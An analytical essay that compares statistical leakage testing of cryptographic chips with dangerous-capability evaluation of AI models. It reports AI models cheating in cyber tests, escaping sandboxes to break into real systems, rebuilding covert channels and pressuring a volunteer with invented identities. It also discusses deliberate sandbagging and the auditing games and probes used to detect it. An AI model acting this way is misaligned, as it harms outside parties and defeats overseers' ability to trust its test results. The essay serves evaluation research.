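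Cheating is harder to exclude. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models looked for solutions online, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, and probed the test software for the answer. AISI used another language model to review the records of its cyber tests and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

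These are attempts, and most of the concern is about the ones that succeed unnoticed. AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has affected their published figures. They could not have relied on asking the models, which did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating did significantly affect.

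A flag therefore proves that the model obtained the string, but someone has to examine how the model got it. The chip laboratory has an easier job because a chip cannot look for a way around the test.

Some cheating is also evidence of the ability being tested. If a model in a hacking test breaks into the scoring system to steal the answer, it has not solved the exercise, and its score should not count. But the break-in demonstrates hacking, and an evaluator who deletes the run would discard that demonstration.

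### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of this kind. CSIS recounts that during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, there had been a warning weeks earlier, when models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel.

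Other developers made similar disclosures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's own incident in the same month. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several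 cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI deliberately gave the models in its test internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have, so they did not escape from anything. It had no system to monitor the runs in real time. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

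Both organisations have since tightened their procedures. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a solution. Also in October, US agencies led by CISA (cybersecurity) and the NSA (signals intelligence) issued voluntary guidance urging developers to better isolate their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

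Someone who favours demonstration can reasonably treat these incidents as failures of isolation. In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the models reached real systems because testers had left a connection open, by mistake or by choice. Zero Energy ran without internet access and still produced one of the clearest demonstrations of the year. Changing the method would not remove the problem either, because noise injection also requires the model to attempt the task.

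The OpenAI case is harder to explain this way, because the models broke through the isolation themselves. The better a model is at hacking, the stronger the barrier around the test has to be, and the tester does not know how good the model is until the test is over. AISI's answer is to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance how far it could get. This makes tests safer but less realistic. If a model succeeds without internet access, the result is more impressive, but if it fails, the tester has to consider whether an attacker's copy with access would have succeeded.

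## The view that detection should guide the strongest possible evaluator

A failed attack may only mean that the tester was less capable than a real attacker, and statistical evidence of a leak does not show what an attacker could do with it. Azouaoui and colleagues recommend using leak detection and attacks together. The tester looks for leaks first, uses the results to plan an attack, and has every advantage the manufacturer can provide.

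### Detect and then attack

Azouaoui and colleagues distinguish "detect and then attack" from "detect and then stop", which is the ISO standard's approach to symmetric ciphers. The statistical test can be the same in both, but its errors have different consequences. If the tester stops after detection, a false positive fails a sound chip. If the tester goes on to attack after a false positive, they will find no leak to exploit and lose some time, but the chip can still pass.

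Missing a leak also matters less if the test finds another, because one leak confirmed by an attack is enough to fail the chip. In Whitnall and Oswald's example with 30 leaks of size 0.04, ISO's level 3 test had only about a 9% chance of finding any particular leak, but a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the test finds none, however, the tester does not know where to attack and is little better off than one who had planned to stop after the test.

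Whitnall and Oswald proposed a similar two-stage approach for the statistical testing itself. In an exploratory stage, the tester would learn roughly where the leaks are and how the readings at different moments depend on one another. In a confirmatory stage, the tester would run a few carefully chosen tests, with enough traces to detect leaks of the expected size. This would help in practice because the formula for the number of traces requires the tester to know the size of the leak in advance.

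The exploratory stage should also reduce the number of traces needed in the second stage. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that finding a single leak of size 0.04 among 100,000 readings takes about 110,000 traces, because so many comparisons require a very strict threshold. If the exploratory stage had narrowed the search to ten readings, the second stage would need about 50,000 traces by the same formula, although the exploration would also require traces. Whitnall and Oswald left the details of the procedure to later work.

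### Starting from the worst case

A laboratory that imitates the best practical attacker must first decide what that attacker could do. Azouaoui and colleagues think it is easier to define the worst case. Their worst-case evaluator has the source code or hardware design, chooses the inputs and secret keys, and knows the random numbers the chip uses to disguise its data. It can also switch off countermeasures if the chip allows it. Some of this access can be temporary. For example, a manufacturer can let its software reveal the random numbers in the laboratory and remove that function before sale.

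The evaluator first tries to attack the chip with all these advantages, then gives them up one at a time and records how much harder the attack becomes. Azouaoui and colleagues call this a backwards evaluation. It produces a series of estimates instead of a single pass or fail, and shows the manufacturer how far the chip's security depends on keeping its design secret.

*Worst-case side-channel security* (Bronchain, 2022), a doctoral thesis, defends the approach with Kerckhoffs's principle that everything about a cryptographic system except the keys should be public. Cipher designers already follow this principle, but chip evaluators often do not. Bronchain is mainly concerned that chips stay in use for years while attacks improve. An estimate based on today's best attack will go out of date, whereas a worst-case estimate should already allow for much of the improvement. Someone with better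 measuring equipment or a better statistical model might still outperform the evaluator, so Bronchain often describes such evaluations as only "close to" worst-case.

### The French agency's protected software

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published an implementation of AES that combines several countermeasures, including masking and a changing order of operations. ANSSI's preliminary assessment used up to 100,000 measurements and found no dependence between them and the secret data, so a tester who stopped there would have had no reason to fail the software.

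Bronchain and Standaert (2019) then examined it as worst-case evaluators in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, with equipment worth a few thousand euros. Using fewer than 2,000 measurements, they cut the number of possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to below 2³² (about 4 billion), few enough for a computer to try them all.

Azouaoui and colleagues identify two kinds of access without which the attack becomes substantially harder. The evaluators had the source code, so they could see how the countermeasures fitted together and deal with each one separately instead of overcoming their combined effect. They also knew the random numbers during their preparation, which let them learn efficiently how the measurements reflected the hidden data. Bronchain and Standaert found that some steps were trivial for a person who had read the code but hard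 to automate without it, even with machine learning.

Azouaoui and colleagues put the gap between the two results at more than a factor of 50, but this is not a controlled comparison. The figure of 2,000 covers only the attack, not the 500,000 measurements the evaluators had first recorded with known keys and random numbers. They also used a different chip from the one in ANSSI's assessment. Whitnall and Oswald would expect some gap anyway, because an attacker who looks for one particular weakness with a tool made for it needs less data than a general test does. They warn against treating the number of traces in a detection test as a measure of how well a chip resists attack.

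ANSSI published the code for research and did not claim that it was ready for certification, so the case does not reflect badly on the agency. Bronchain and Standaert attribute their result to the difficulty of protecting ordinary commercial chips, which produce little noise to hide a leak, rather than to flaws in the design.

Access mattered less in a second case that Azouaoui and colleagues describe, an unprotected implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography, a common kind of public-key encryption. Knowing the code helped the evaluators reach a strong attack quickly, but strong attacks were still possible without it because the software had many easily found leaks. A clean result from an uninformed tester is therefore hardest to trust when the product is well protected.

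### Standing in for users and models

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar proposal for AI. It argues that if developers replace every person or model they do not trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, they can treat the result of elicitation as an upper limit on what a model will do in use.

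A team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse a model. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. But no team could stand in for everyone who works on machine learning, and published methods keep improving, so a developer has to repeat its tests. Retesting works only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still restrict it.

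Evaluators also need a stand-in for the model, because it may perform better in real use than in a test. Redwood Research considers two ways to bring out the model's full ability.

One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests instead of refusing them. The developer has to think of every way the model might underperform. Redwood Research's examples are sandbagging, a remaining reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating people when the model could do better in its own way. The developer also has to assume that the helpful-only training removed these behaviours. This assumption is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up in training if it included some dangerous tasks. It is less plausible for a model that holds back only on the few tasks that matter most, because the training might never include them.

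The developer then has to argue separately that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. It can show that the model could not work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does not fail easy problems while solving harder ones. None of this evidence is conclusive. Redwood Research judged the models of the time barely capable of the necessary reasoning, yet Mistral Large sandbagged deliberately in one of the noise-injection experiments. For some abilities, nobody knows what score to expect, so a low score would not look suspicious.

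The other approach is to train the model on the dangerous skill itself and test it on separate tasks. This can correct sandbagging only if the model also holds back during training. Suppose the developer trains the model on five of ten tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, that task may be in the test set, and the training will not correct that behaviour. Making the training tasks more like the test tasks reduces this risk, but the model may then learn a skill it did not have before.

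Training also has to reward the model for doing better. Human graders may fail to recognise a better answer, and human demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do with its own approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the experts might have made the agents perform worse.

Even with the right rewards, the training may not work. Redwood Research expects a few examples to remove simple sandbagging, and one example was enough for the models that Taylor and colleagues built. But training might not remove a rare lapse or bring out an ability that the model develops only over weeks of use. Developers can test the method on model organisms built to underperform. However, an ordinary model might underperform for different reasons, and the test can only show that training recovers abilities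 the developer already knew about.

In this scheme, signs of sandbagging help the developer decide how thorough to be. Redwood Research thinks prompting will probably be enough if the developer can show that sandbagging is unlikely, and that otherwise the developer should train the model for the task. A suspicious sign then leads to a stronger test, much as in "detect and then attack". But a developer that skips the training because nothing looks suspicious is relying on signs whose statistical power is unknown.

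### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had confirmed that the default version did not reach its "High" threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how capable the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if an attacker trained it further. They acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

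Wallace and colleagues compared their modified model with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below High, and with leading open-weight models from other developers. On average, the modified model scored below o3. In biology, it was about level with the best open-weight models or slightly ahead. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

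If the strongest plausible attacker cannot reach a threshold, weaker ones presumably cannot either, so a reassuring result makes the second half of a backwards evaluation unnecessary. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data and simple tools may have kept them from bringing out everything the model could do. Without hints, every model scored zero in the simulated networks they used for cybersecurity, so those results could not show which model was more capable.

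The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because those models did not get the same special training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The researchers also warn more generally that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

The comparison with o3 is reliable only if OpenAI's assessment of o3 is. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, noted that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI has not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

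### Cost, access and realism

Azouaoui and colleagues argue that a worst-case evaluation of a chip can take less effort, because an informed evaluator has less to guess and can use simpler tools. Bronchain analysed public recordings from a chip running masked AES, using knowledge of the random numbers. The preparation and attack together took less than four minutes on a laptop, excluding the time spent making the recordings. The effort is harder to avoid in AI, where developers need experts to prepare training data for each dangerous skill. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to give every comparison model the same training.

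Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. METR reviewed descriptions of the method, preliminary results and test records under a nondisclosure agreement, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of its six most urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. The review improved the study, but OpenAI still ran the worst-case evaluation of a model it wanted to release.

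Another objection is that a worst-case evaluator has advantages that no real attacker will have. A chip might therefore fail its evaluation because of an attack that nobody outside the laboratory could carry out, or a developer might hold back a useful model for a similar reason. Removing the advantages one at a time should reveal these cases.

Bronchain also used simulated devices to test whether knowing the random numbers ultimately leads to a better attack. When the masking worked as intended, methods without this knowledge eventually performed just as well but needed more practice recordings. This suggests that the extra access mainly reduces the preparation needed, and that a determined attacker could catch up without it. But the simulated devices were much simpler than ANSSI's software, and machine-learning attacks on that software struggled without knowledge of its design.

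In AI, the assumed attacker may also be too weak. METR notes that its review did not cover people with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. Later attackers will have better methods than OpenAI's researchers had in August 2025, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

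## Whether a positive signal shows a real capability

Without a follow-up attack to expose false alarms, the reliability of a leak-detection verdict depends on the test's false-positive rate. Whitnall and Oswald found that this rate was very high for the 2016 ISO standard. False positives limit reliability in the same way when a developer treats a suspicious pattern in a model as proof of an ability.

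### A separate test at every reading

The tester repeats TVLA's t-test at every reading on a trace, and the standard's 5% significance level applies to each test separately. On a trace with 600 readings, about 30 tests will therefore cross the threshold by chance even if the chip leaks nothing.

The standard kept TVLA's repeat on a second batch of traces. At any given reading, the chance of a false alarm in both batches and in the same direction is half of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.00125. Whitnall and Oswald give the chance of at least one such match somewhere on the trace as:

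1 − (1 − α²/2)ᵐ

Here α is the significance level and m is the number of readings. With α = 0.05 and m = 600, the result is about 0.53, so a sound chip is slightly more likely to fail than to pass.

Most traces are longer than that. Whitnall and Oswald's example from a small processor has 1,400 readings, for which the formula gives 83%, and they expect a typical software implementation to produce about 100,000. The tests that sort traces by the value of one bit or byte add more comparisons. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that anyone who followed the standard strictly would fail every device "with extremely high probability".

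The formula assumes that readings are independent, but neighbouring readings on a real trace tend to be correlated, which should make the true rate somewhat lower. However, when Whitnall and Oswald simulated tests with the correlations they had measured on the processor, the error rates were about the same as with independent readings.

A test with so many false positives gives little information even when the chip leaks. Suppose the 1,400 readings include 30 small leaks of the size Whitnall and Oswald observed. By their formulas, this chip would fail about 99% of the time at the standard's level 3, compared with 83% for a chip with no leak. If half the chips submitted leaked in this way, a failure would raise the probability that a chip was leaky only from 50% to about 54%.

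### Stricter tests and the leaks they miss

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each reading. Whitnall and Oswald find that with TVLA's original threshold of 4.5 and the test repeated, false alarms stay very rare until a trace has around ten billion readings.

Some testers use the 4.5 threshold without the repeat, and for them the length of the trace matters much more. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated the chance that a sound chip fails a single round of tests. They also worked out the threshold that would keep this chance at 1%. The table compares their figures with the results of Whitnall and Oswald's formula for the ISO rule:

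| Readings per trace | Sound chips that fail: ISO 2016, with repeat | Sound chips that fail: threshold 4.5, no repeat | Threshold needed for 1%, no repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 12% | 0.07% | 3.89 |
| **1,000** | 71% | 0.7% | 4.42 |
| **10,000** | Over 99.9% | 6.6% | 4.89 |
| **100,000** | Over 99.9% | 50% | 5.33 |
| **1,000,000** | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 5.73 |

Other researchers had suggested raising the threshold to 5 for long traces, but Ding and colleagues show that 44% of chips without a flaw would still fail when the trace has a million readings. Any fixed threshold gives different false-positive rates for short and long traces.

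Whitnall and Oswald prefer the Bonferroni correction, in which the tester chooses an acceptable risk of any false positive in the whole evaluation and divides it by the number of tests. For an overall risk of 5% and 1,400 readings, each test gets a significance level of about 0.000036. The overall risk then stays at or below 5% however the readings are related, and the tester can use all the traces at once instead of splitting them into two batches.

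The stricter rules miss more leaks. By Whitnall and Oswald's formulas, the ISO rule's 93% chance of finding at least one of the 30 leaks with level 3's 10,000 traces falls to about 39% with the Bonferroni correction, and almost to zero with the 4.5 threshold and the repeat. With level 4's 100,000 traces, all three rules find at least one leak almost every time. The standard's high false-positive rate therefore partly made up for its small samples, but it hurt manufacturers whose chips were sound.

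Two other corrections are less strict but have their own drawbacks. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of reported leaks that are false, not the chance of reporting any false leak. An engineer who wants a list of places to investigate may find this acceptable, but Whitnall and Oswald consider it unsuitable for certification, where one false leak is enough to fail a chip.

Ding and colleagues propose a method called Higher Criticism, which combines the results from all the readings. Many weak leaks can shift the overall pattern even if none stands out individually. The method does about as well as the usual approach when leaks are rare and much better when there are many. Whitnall and Oswald left it out of their comparison because it relies heavily on the readings being independent.

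Even a correct adjustment does not eliminate false positives, so Whitnall and Oswald want evaluators to justify the error rates they accept and publish those rates with the result.

The 2024 edition of the standard may have dealt with part of the problem. The security company Secure-IC, whose chief technology officer was the lead editor, says the revision lets the tester tune the false-positive rate. Secure-IC sells testing tools built around the new edition, so it has an interest in presenting the change favourably. The ISO/IEC introduction also recommends different pass/fail criteria for different classes of device, such as a bare chip and a device running complex software. A tester who can adjust the rate can avoid failing every chip, but two laboratories that choose different rates may reach different verdicts on the same chip.

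### An auditing game with innocent models

AI evaluators have no comparable formula for their false-positive rate. The most informative experiment so far is a blind contest that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025. The researchers came from AISI, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic, and they built their sandbagging models for this contest.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It password-locked two of them to sandbag on certain tasks, and could use the password to confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were not sandbagging. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning problems, programming, difficult science questions, simple hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

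The red team tried to make the benign models look suspicious. One used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The red team padded the third, a small model, with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. One of the sandbagging models also overused double negatives, so the blue team could not treat an odd habit as a sign that a model was benign.

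The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be benign. The rules did not let it compare the five models with one another, because a real evaluator will often have only one model to examine.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours. It read records of the tests with the help of AI tools, tried many prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct examples. It did not learn its first-phase score until the game was over.

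The team gave a probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baobab** | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| **Cedar** | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| **Maple** | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right about only one model, Oak, and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. It wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning answers (92%), but Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking puzzles (75%).

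In the second phase, the team was right about two of the five models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example, which exposed it. Maple's did not, and the team withdrew its accusation. The team also withdrew its accusation against Oak, because it had no time to try the training on the hacking puzzles. It had no time to train Yew either. Later analysis suggested that with those extra experiments, the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

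The team's stated probabilities are likely more extreme than its actual beliefs, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one. They are better read as yes-or-no judgments.

### How the benign models came to look guilty

Some of the false alarms came from reading too much into ordinary behaviour. An AI tool that examined Baobab's science answers flagged its score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to 50% and suggested that the model was aiming for a middling result. Yew was the reference model with padding. Because it looked larger, the blue team expected more of it and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed.

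Changing the prompts misled the team most often. Several benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The team had expected a sandbagging model to improve much more than a benign one when a new prompt got past whatever was limiting the sandbagging model's performance. Models also varied in which prompts they responded to, so the reference model's reaction was a poor guide to what was normal.

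This is partly the multiple-testing problem that also affects chips. Apart from worked examples, the team had 16 special prompts, and trying each on five tasks makes 80 comparisons for one model. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a convincing gain by luck, and the comparisons were independent, a benign model would show at least one such gain about 98% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that with so many combinations, the team could not run each one often enough to be statistically confident. A correction such as Bonferroni would reduce the false alarms caused by luck, but not those that occur because a benign model reliably does better with a different prompt.

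The probes did better. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated on many tasks, and no other model's were consistently elevated. But the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and had some reason not to. Double negatives repeatedly triggered them in both Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with the larger and more varied set the researchers used later. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked its full ability.

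After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. They found features related to errors and hedging in the sandbagging models. But in the original model, from which the red team had made both sandbagging models, the most active feature during the tests was one for refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. A blue team that saw this feature in a benign model might well have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging.

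An easier trial game suggests that the decoys caused many of the errors. Like the final game, it had two sandbagging and three benign models, but its benign models had no distracting habits. With 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged none of the benign models. The final game's false-alarm rate of three out of three is therefore a poor estimate of how often evaluators would wrongly suspect an ordinary model, but it does show that harmless quirks can cause methods that work on simpler models to fail.

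Taylor and colleagues list several other limitations. The red team trained the two models to sandbag directly, so the models did not have to reason about when or how to do it. A model that had to work this out for itself might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, or it might resist the testers' methods more cleverly. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and every task had answers that were easy to check. The researchers tried some methods only after the game, when they had the advantage of knowing which models were sandbagging. Because there was only one blue team, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to its members rather than its methods.

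### The missing control

A chip tester can set a false-positive rate without a chip known to be secure. The two groups of traces come from the same chip with the same key and differ only in their inputs, so if the chip doesn't leak, statistical theory predicts how large the t-values will be. Evaluators have no comparable theory for how much a benign model will improve when it gets a better prompt or a training example. In the second phase of the game, Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning problems.

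Evaluators therefore need a baseline, ideally from a model that matches the suspect model in every way except that it lacks the ability. Such a model seldom exists. A developer could try to remove the ability from a copy, but would then have to prove that it was gone and not just hidden. That proof would require the same test that the copy is supposed to help calibrate. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem in their auditing game. They required every benign model to score within five points of the model it came from, because they had no reliable way to tell a lost ability from a concealed one.

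Researchers who study the inside of AI models can partly check whether a positive signal is real by repeating the analysis on copies of the model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends this check, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs, because the analysts had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

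One of the paper's experiments tested whether a probe could use the internal activity of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than chance. But probes on 100 randomised copies also beat chance, and the trained model's advantage over the copies was not statistically significant at any layer. Correcting for multiple testing would not have revealed this problem, because the trained model's results were so far above chance. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, probes on the trained model's middle layers did outperform those on the random copies.

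A useful check on a probe for a dangerous ability is to run it on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe also gives a positive result there, it is picking up something in the text or the architecture, not something the model has learned. The check takes little compute to repeat. With 20 random copies, the smallest p-value a tester can obtain is 1 in 21, or just under 5%, and more copies allow a stricter test.

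A random network lacks every ability, including the ability to read the question. If a probe does better on the trained model than on a random network, it might be detecting the model's general knowledge of biology, or the fact that the prompt looks like an exam. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to compare the trained model with a competent model that lacks only the dangerous skill.

An evaluator would also need many benign models. To be 95% confident that a method's false-positive rate is below 5%, they would have to try it on 59 independent benign models without a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues had six benign models across their two games.

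More benign models would not help if the researchers could not say how these differed from sandbagging models. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, write in a commentary on the game that the method they used to create sandbagging models "is not structurally different to benign under-elicitation". In both cases, the model does better under some circumstances than others. The blue team was supposed to flag one kind of model and clear the other, although both could respond to its tests in the same way.

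They suggest two ways they could have avoided this. One was to train the benign models to their full performance before the game, so that only the sandbagging models had room to improve. But an evaluator cannot assume that a real model has reached its full performance, because it may be far below its best for reasons other than sandbagging. The other was to require the sandbagging models to represent themselves as deliberately underperforming, which would have given the probes something more specific to detect. Taylor and Bloom think their two models did this only weakly, if at all.

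### When a benign model's gain is useful

Baobab's 10-point gain was a false positive only because the blue team was looking for sandbagging. The gain is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model reaches a capability threshold, because the model can do better than its first score suggested. Someone who misuses the model will benefit from the extra ability whether the model was hiding it or the testers had prompted it badly.

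Taylor and colleagues similarly distinguish sandbagging detection from elicitation. Detection has to identify the models that are sandbagging without flagging those that aren't, while elicitation only has to ensure that no model is still underperforming. They recommend that developers investigate training on the evaluation task itself as a routine step before dangerous-capability tests. A developer who trains every model this way does not first have to decide which ones are suspicious.

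Which of Oak's score gains to use depends on the question. Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking puzzles with its password, which is the amount it had been withholding. In the later analysis, one training example raised its score by about 35 points. The 35-point gain greatly overstates Oak's sandbagging, but it is more useful than the 13-point gain for estimating what the model could do with a little help.

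Elicitation can itself produce false positives. After training on one example, most of the models scored nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example. These scores are no evidence that the models could beat a different opponent. The blue team also trained each model for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test, which favours lucky results. A tester can guard against both problems by using one set of tasks to choose the version and another to measure its ability, with enough variety that memorised answers do not help.

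The training is not always possible. Outside testers often lack the access they need to train a model, and developers may have no ideal answer to show it in open-ended work such as research. Taylor and Bloom expect the method to be difficult for many of the tasks that matter. Training on a different task is an unreliable substitute. It restored much of Cedar's performance, but Oak sandbagged on only one kind of task and barely improved on it unless the training used that kind of task.

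Sandbagging detection is still needed even when elicitation succeeds. The AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. A developer who trains every model before testing it may get a good estimate of its abilities without learning whether it had been holding back. If it had, the developer would have reason to distrust its behaviour on other tests too, including tests of whether it is safe to use.

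## What can be concluded when a test finds nothing

A chip that passes a leakage test may have no leak, or it may have one that the test was too weak to find. A pass is hard to interpret without knowing the test's statistical power. Whitnall and Oswald note that the original TVLA proposal did not discuss power. The 2016 ISO standard fixed the risk of a false positive in each test, but testers had to work out the risk of a false negative themselves.

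### How small a leak the test can find

Under Whitnall and Oswald's formula, a single test needs 52 / d² traces to have a 95% chance of finding a leak of size d. The smallest leak that a test with N traces will find that often is therefore about 7.2 / √N. This is 0.072 for the standard's 10,000 traces at level 3 and 0.023 for 100,000 traces at level 4.

Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on two small processors and an RFID chip to find out what size of leak matters in practice. They measured the leak at each moment where a simple attack consistently recovered the right part of the key. The median size ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 across the devices, and a single level 3 test would almost always find a leak that large. But the smallest exploited leak was about 0.04 on each processor and 0.06 on the RFID chip. Finding a leak of 0.04 takes more than three times as many traces as level 3 provides.

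These sizes are rough, because an estimate from 10,000 traces has a standard error of about 0.02. The table applies the formula to a single test at one reading, with a 5% significance level:

| Size of leak (d) | Chance of finding it with 10,000 traces | Chance with 100,000 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1,300 |
| **0.04** | 52% | Over 99.9% | 32,487 |
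| **0.01** | 7% | 35% | About 520,000 |
| **0.001** | 2.8% | 3.6% | About 52 million |

Even with no leak, chance would push the t-value over the threshold in a given direction 2.5% of the time, so at a size of 0.001 the level 3 test hardly distinguishes a leaky chip from a sound one.

A leak as small as 0.001 can matter, because Whitnall and Oswald cite successful attacks on masked hardware that used up to 500 million traces. They want evaluators to recognise leaks of this size as a separate category, "tiny". If a chip has many such leaks, the tester has more chances to find one, but not enough to make up for their size. In their example of 30 leaks among 1,400 readings, a tester who repeats the test as ISO requires would need about 17 million traces, 170 times the number at level 4, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

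The tester has to choose the size of interest before the test, using outside evidence such as attacks on similar devices. Using the difference that the test measured is circular, because the calculated power then depends only on the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the significance threshold always gives a power of 50%.

### What the test never looked for

Statistical power describes only the leaks that a test is designed to find. For everything else, Whitnall and Oswald borrow the idea of coverage from software testing, where it means the share of a program's code that the tests run. They suggest asking which inputs and keys the evaluator tried, which values inside the encryption the evaluator targeted, and which moments or combinations of moments the evaluator examined. They also ask which side channels the evaluator measured, since a chip can reveal information through timing,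 temperature, light and sound as well as power consumption.

No evaluation can cover everything. AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of key and input, so a tester has to assume that a tiny sample represents the rest. Whitnall and Oswald consider the 2016 standard's coverage "quite limited". The standard uses one fixed key and, in the fixed-versus-random test, one fixed input. Its other tests target only a few internal values.

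The test in the 2016 standard also detects only differences in average readings, and masking can remove these without removing the leak. Suppose a chip masks a secret bit by splitting it into two random bits, which are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. The chip processes both bits at once and uses one unit of power for each bit that is 1. It therefore uses either zero or two units when the secret is 0, and always one unit when the secret is 1. The average is one unit in both cases, so a test that compares averages will miss the leak however many traces the tester collects, although the spread of the readings reveals it. Tests for such leaks exist, but the standard does not include them.

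Whitnall and Oswald want evaluators to report the test's error rates, the smallest leak it could detect, and the gaps in its coverage. They also want a statement that an attack may need far fewer traces than detection does, as happened with ANSSI's protected software.

### Intervals that can support a claim of absence

An ordinary t-test can only find evidence of a leak or fail to find it. In *Confident Leakage Assessment* (2018), Bache, Plump and Güneysu proposed extending TVLA with confidence intervals, which they say can also establish that leakage is absent. A confidence interval is the range of leak sizes that fit the data. If the whole range lies below the smallest size that matters, the tester has evidence that any leak at that point is negligible.

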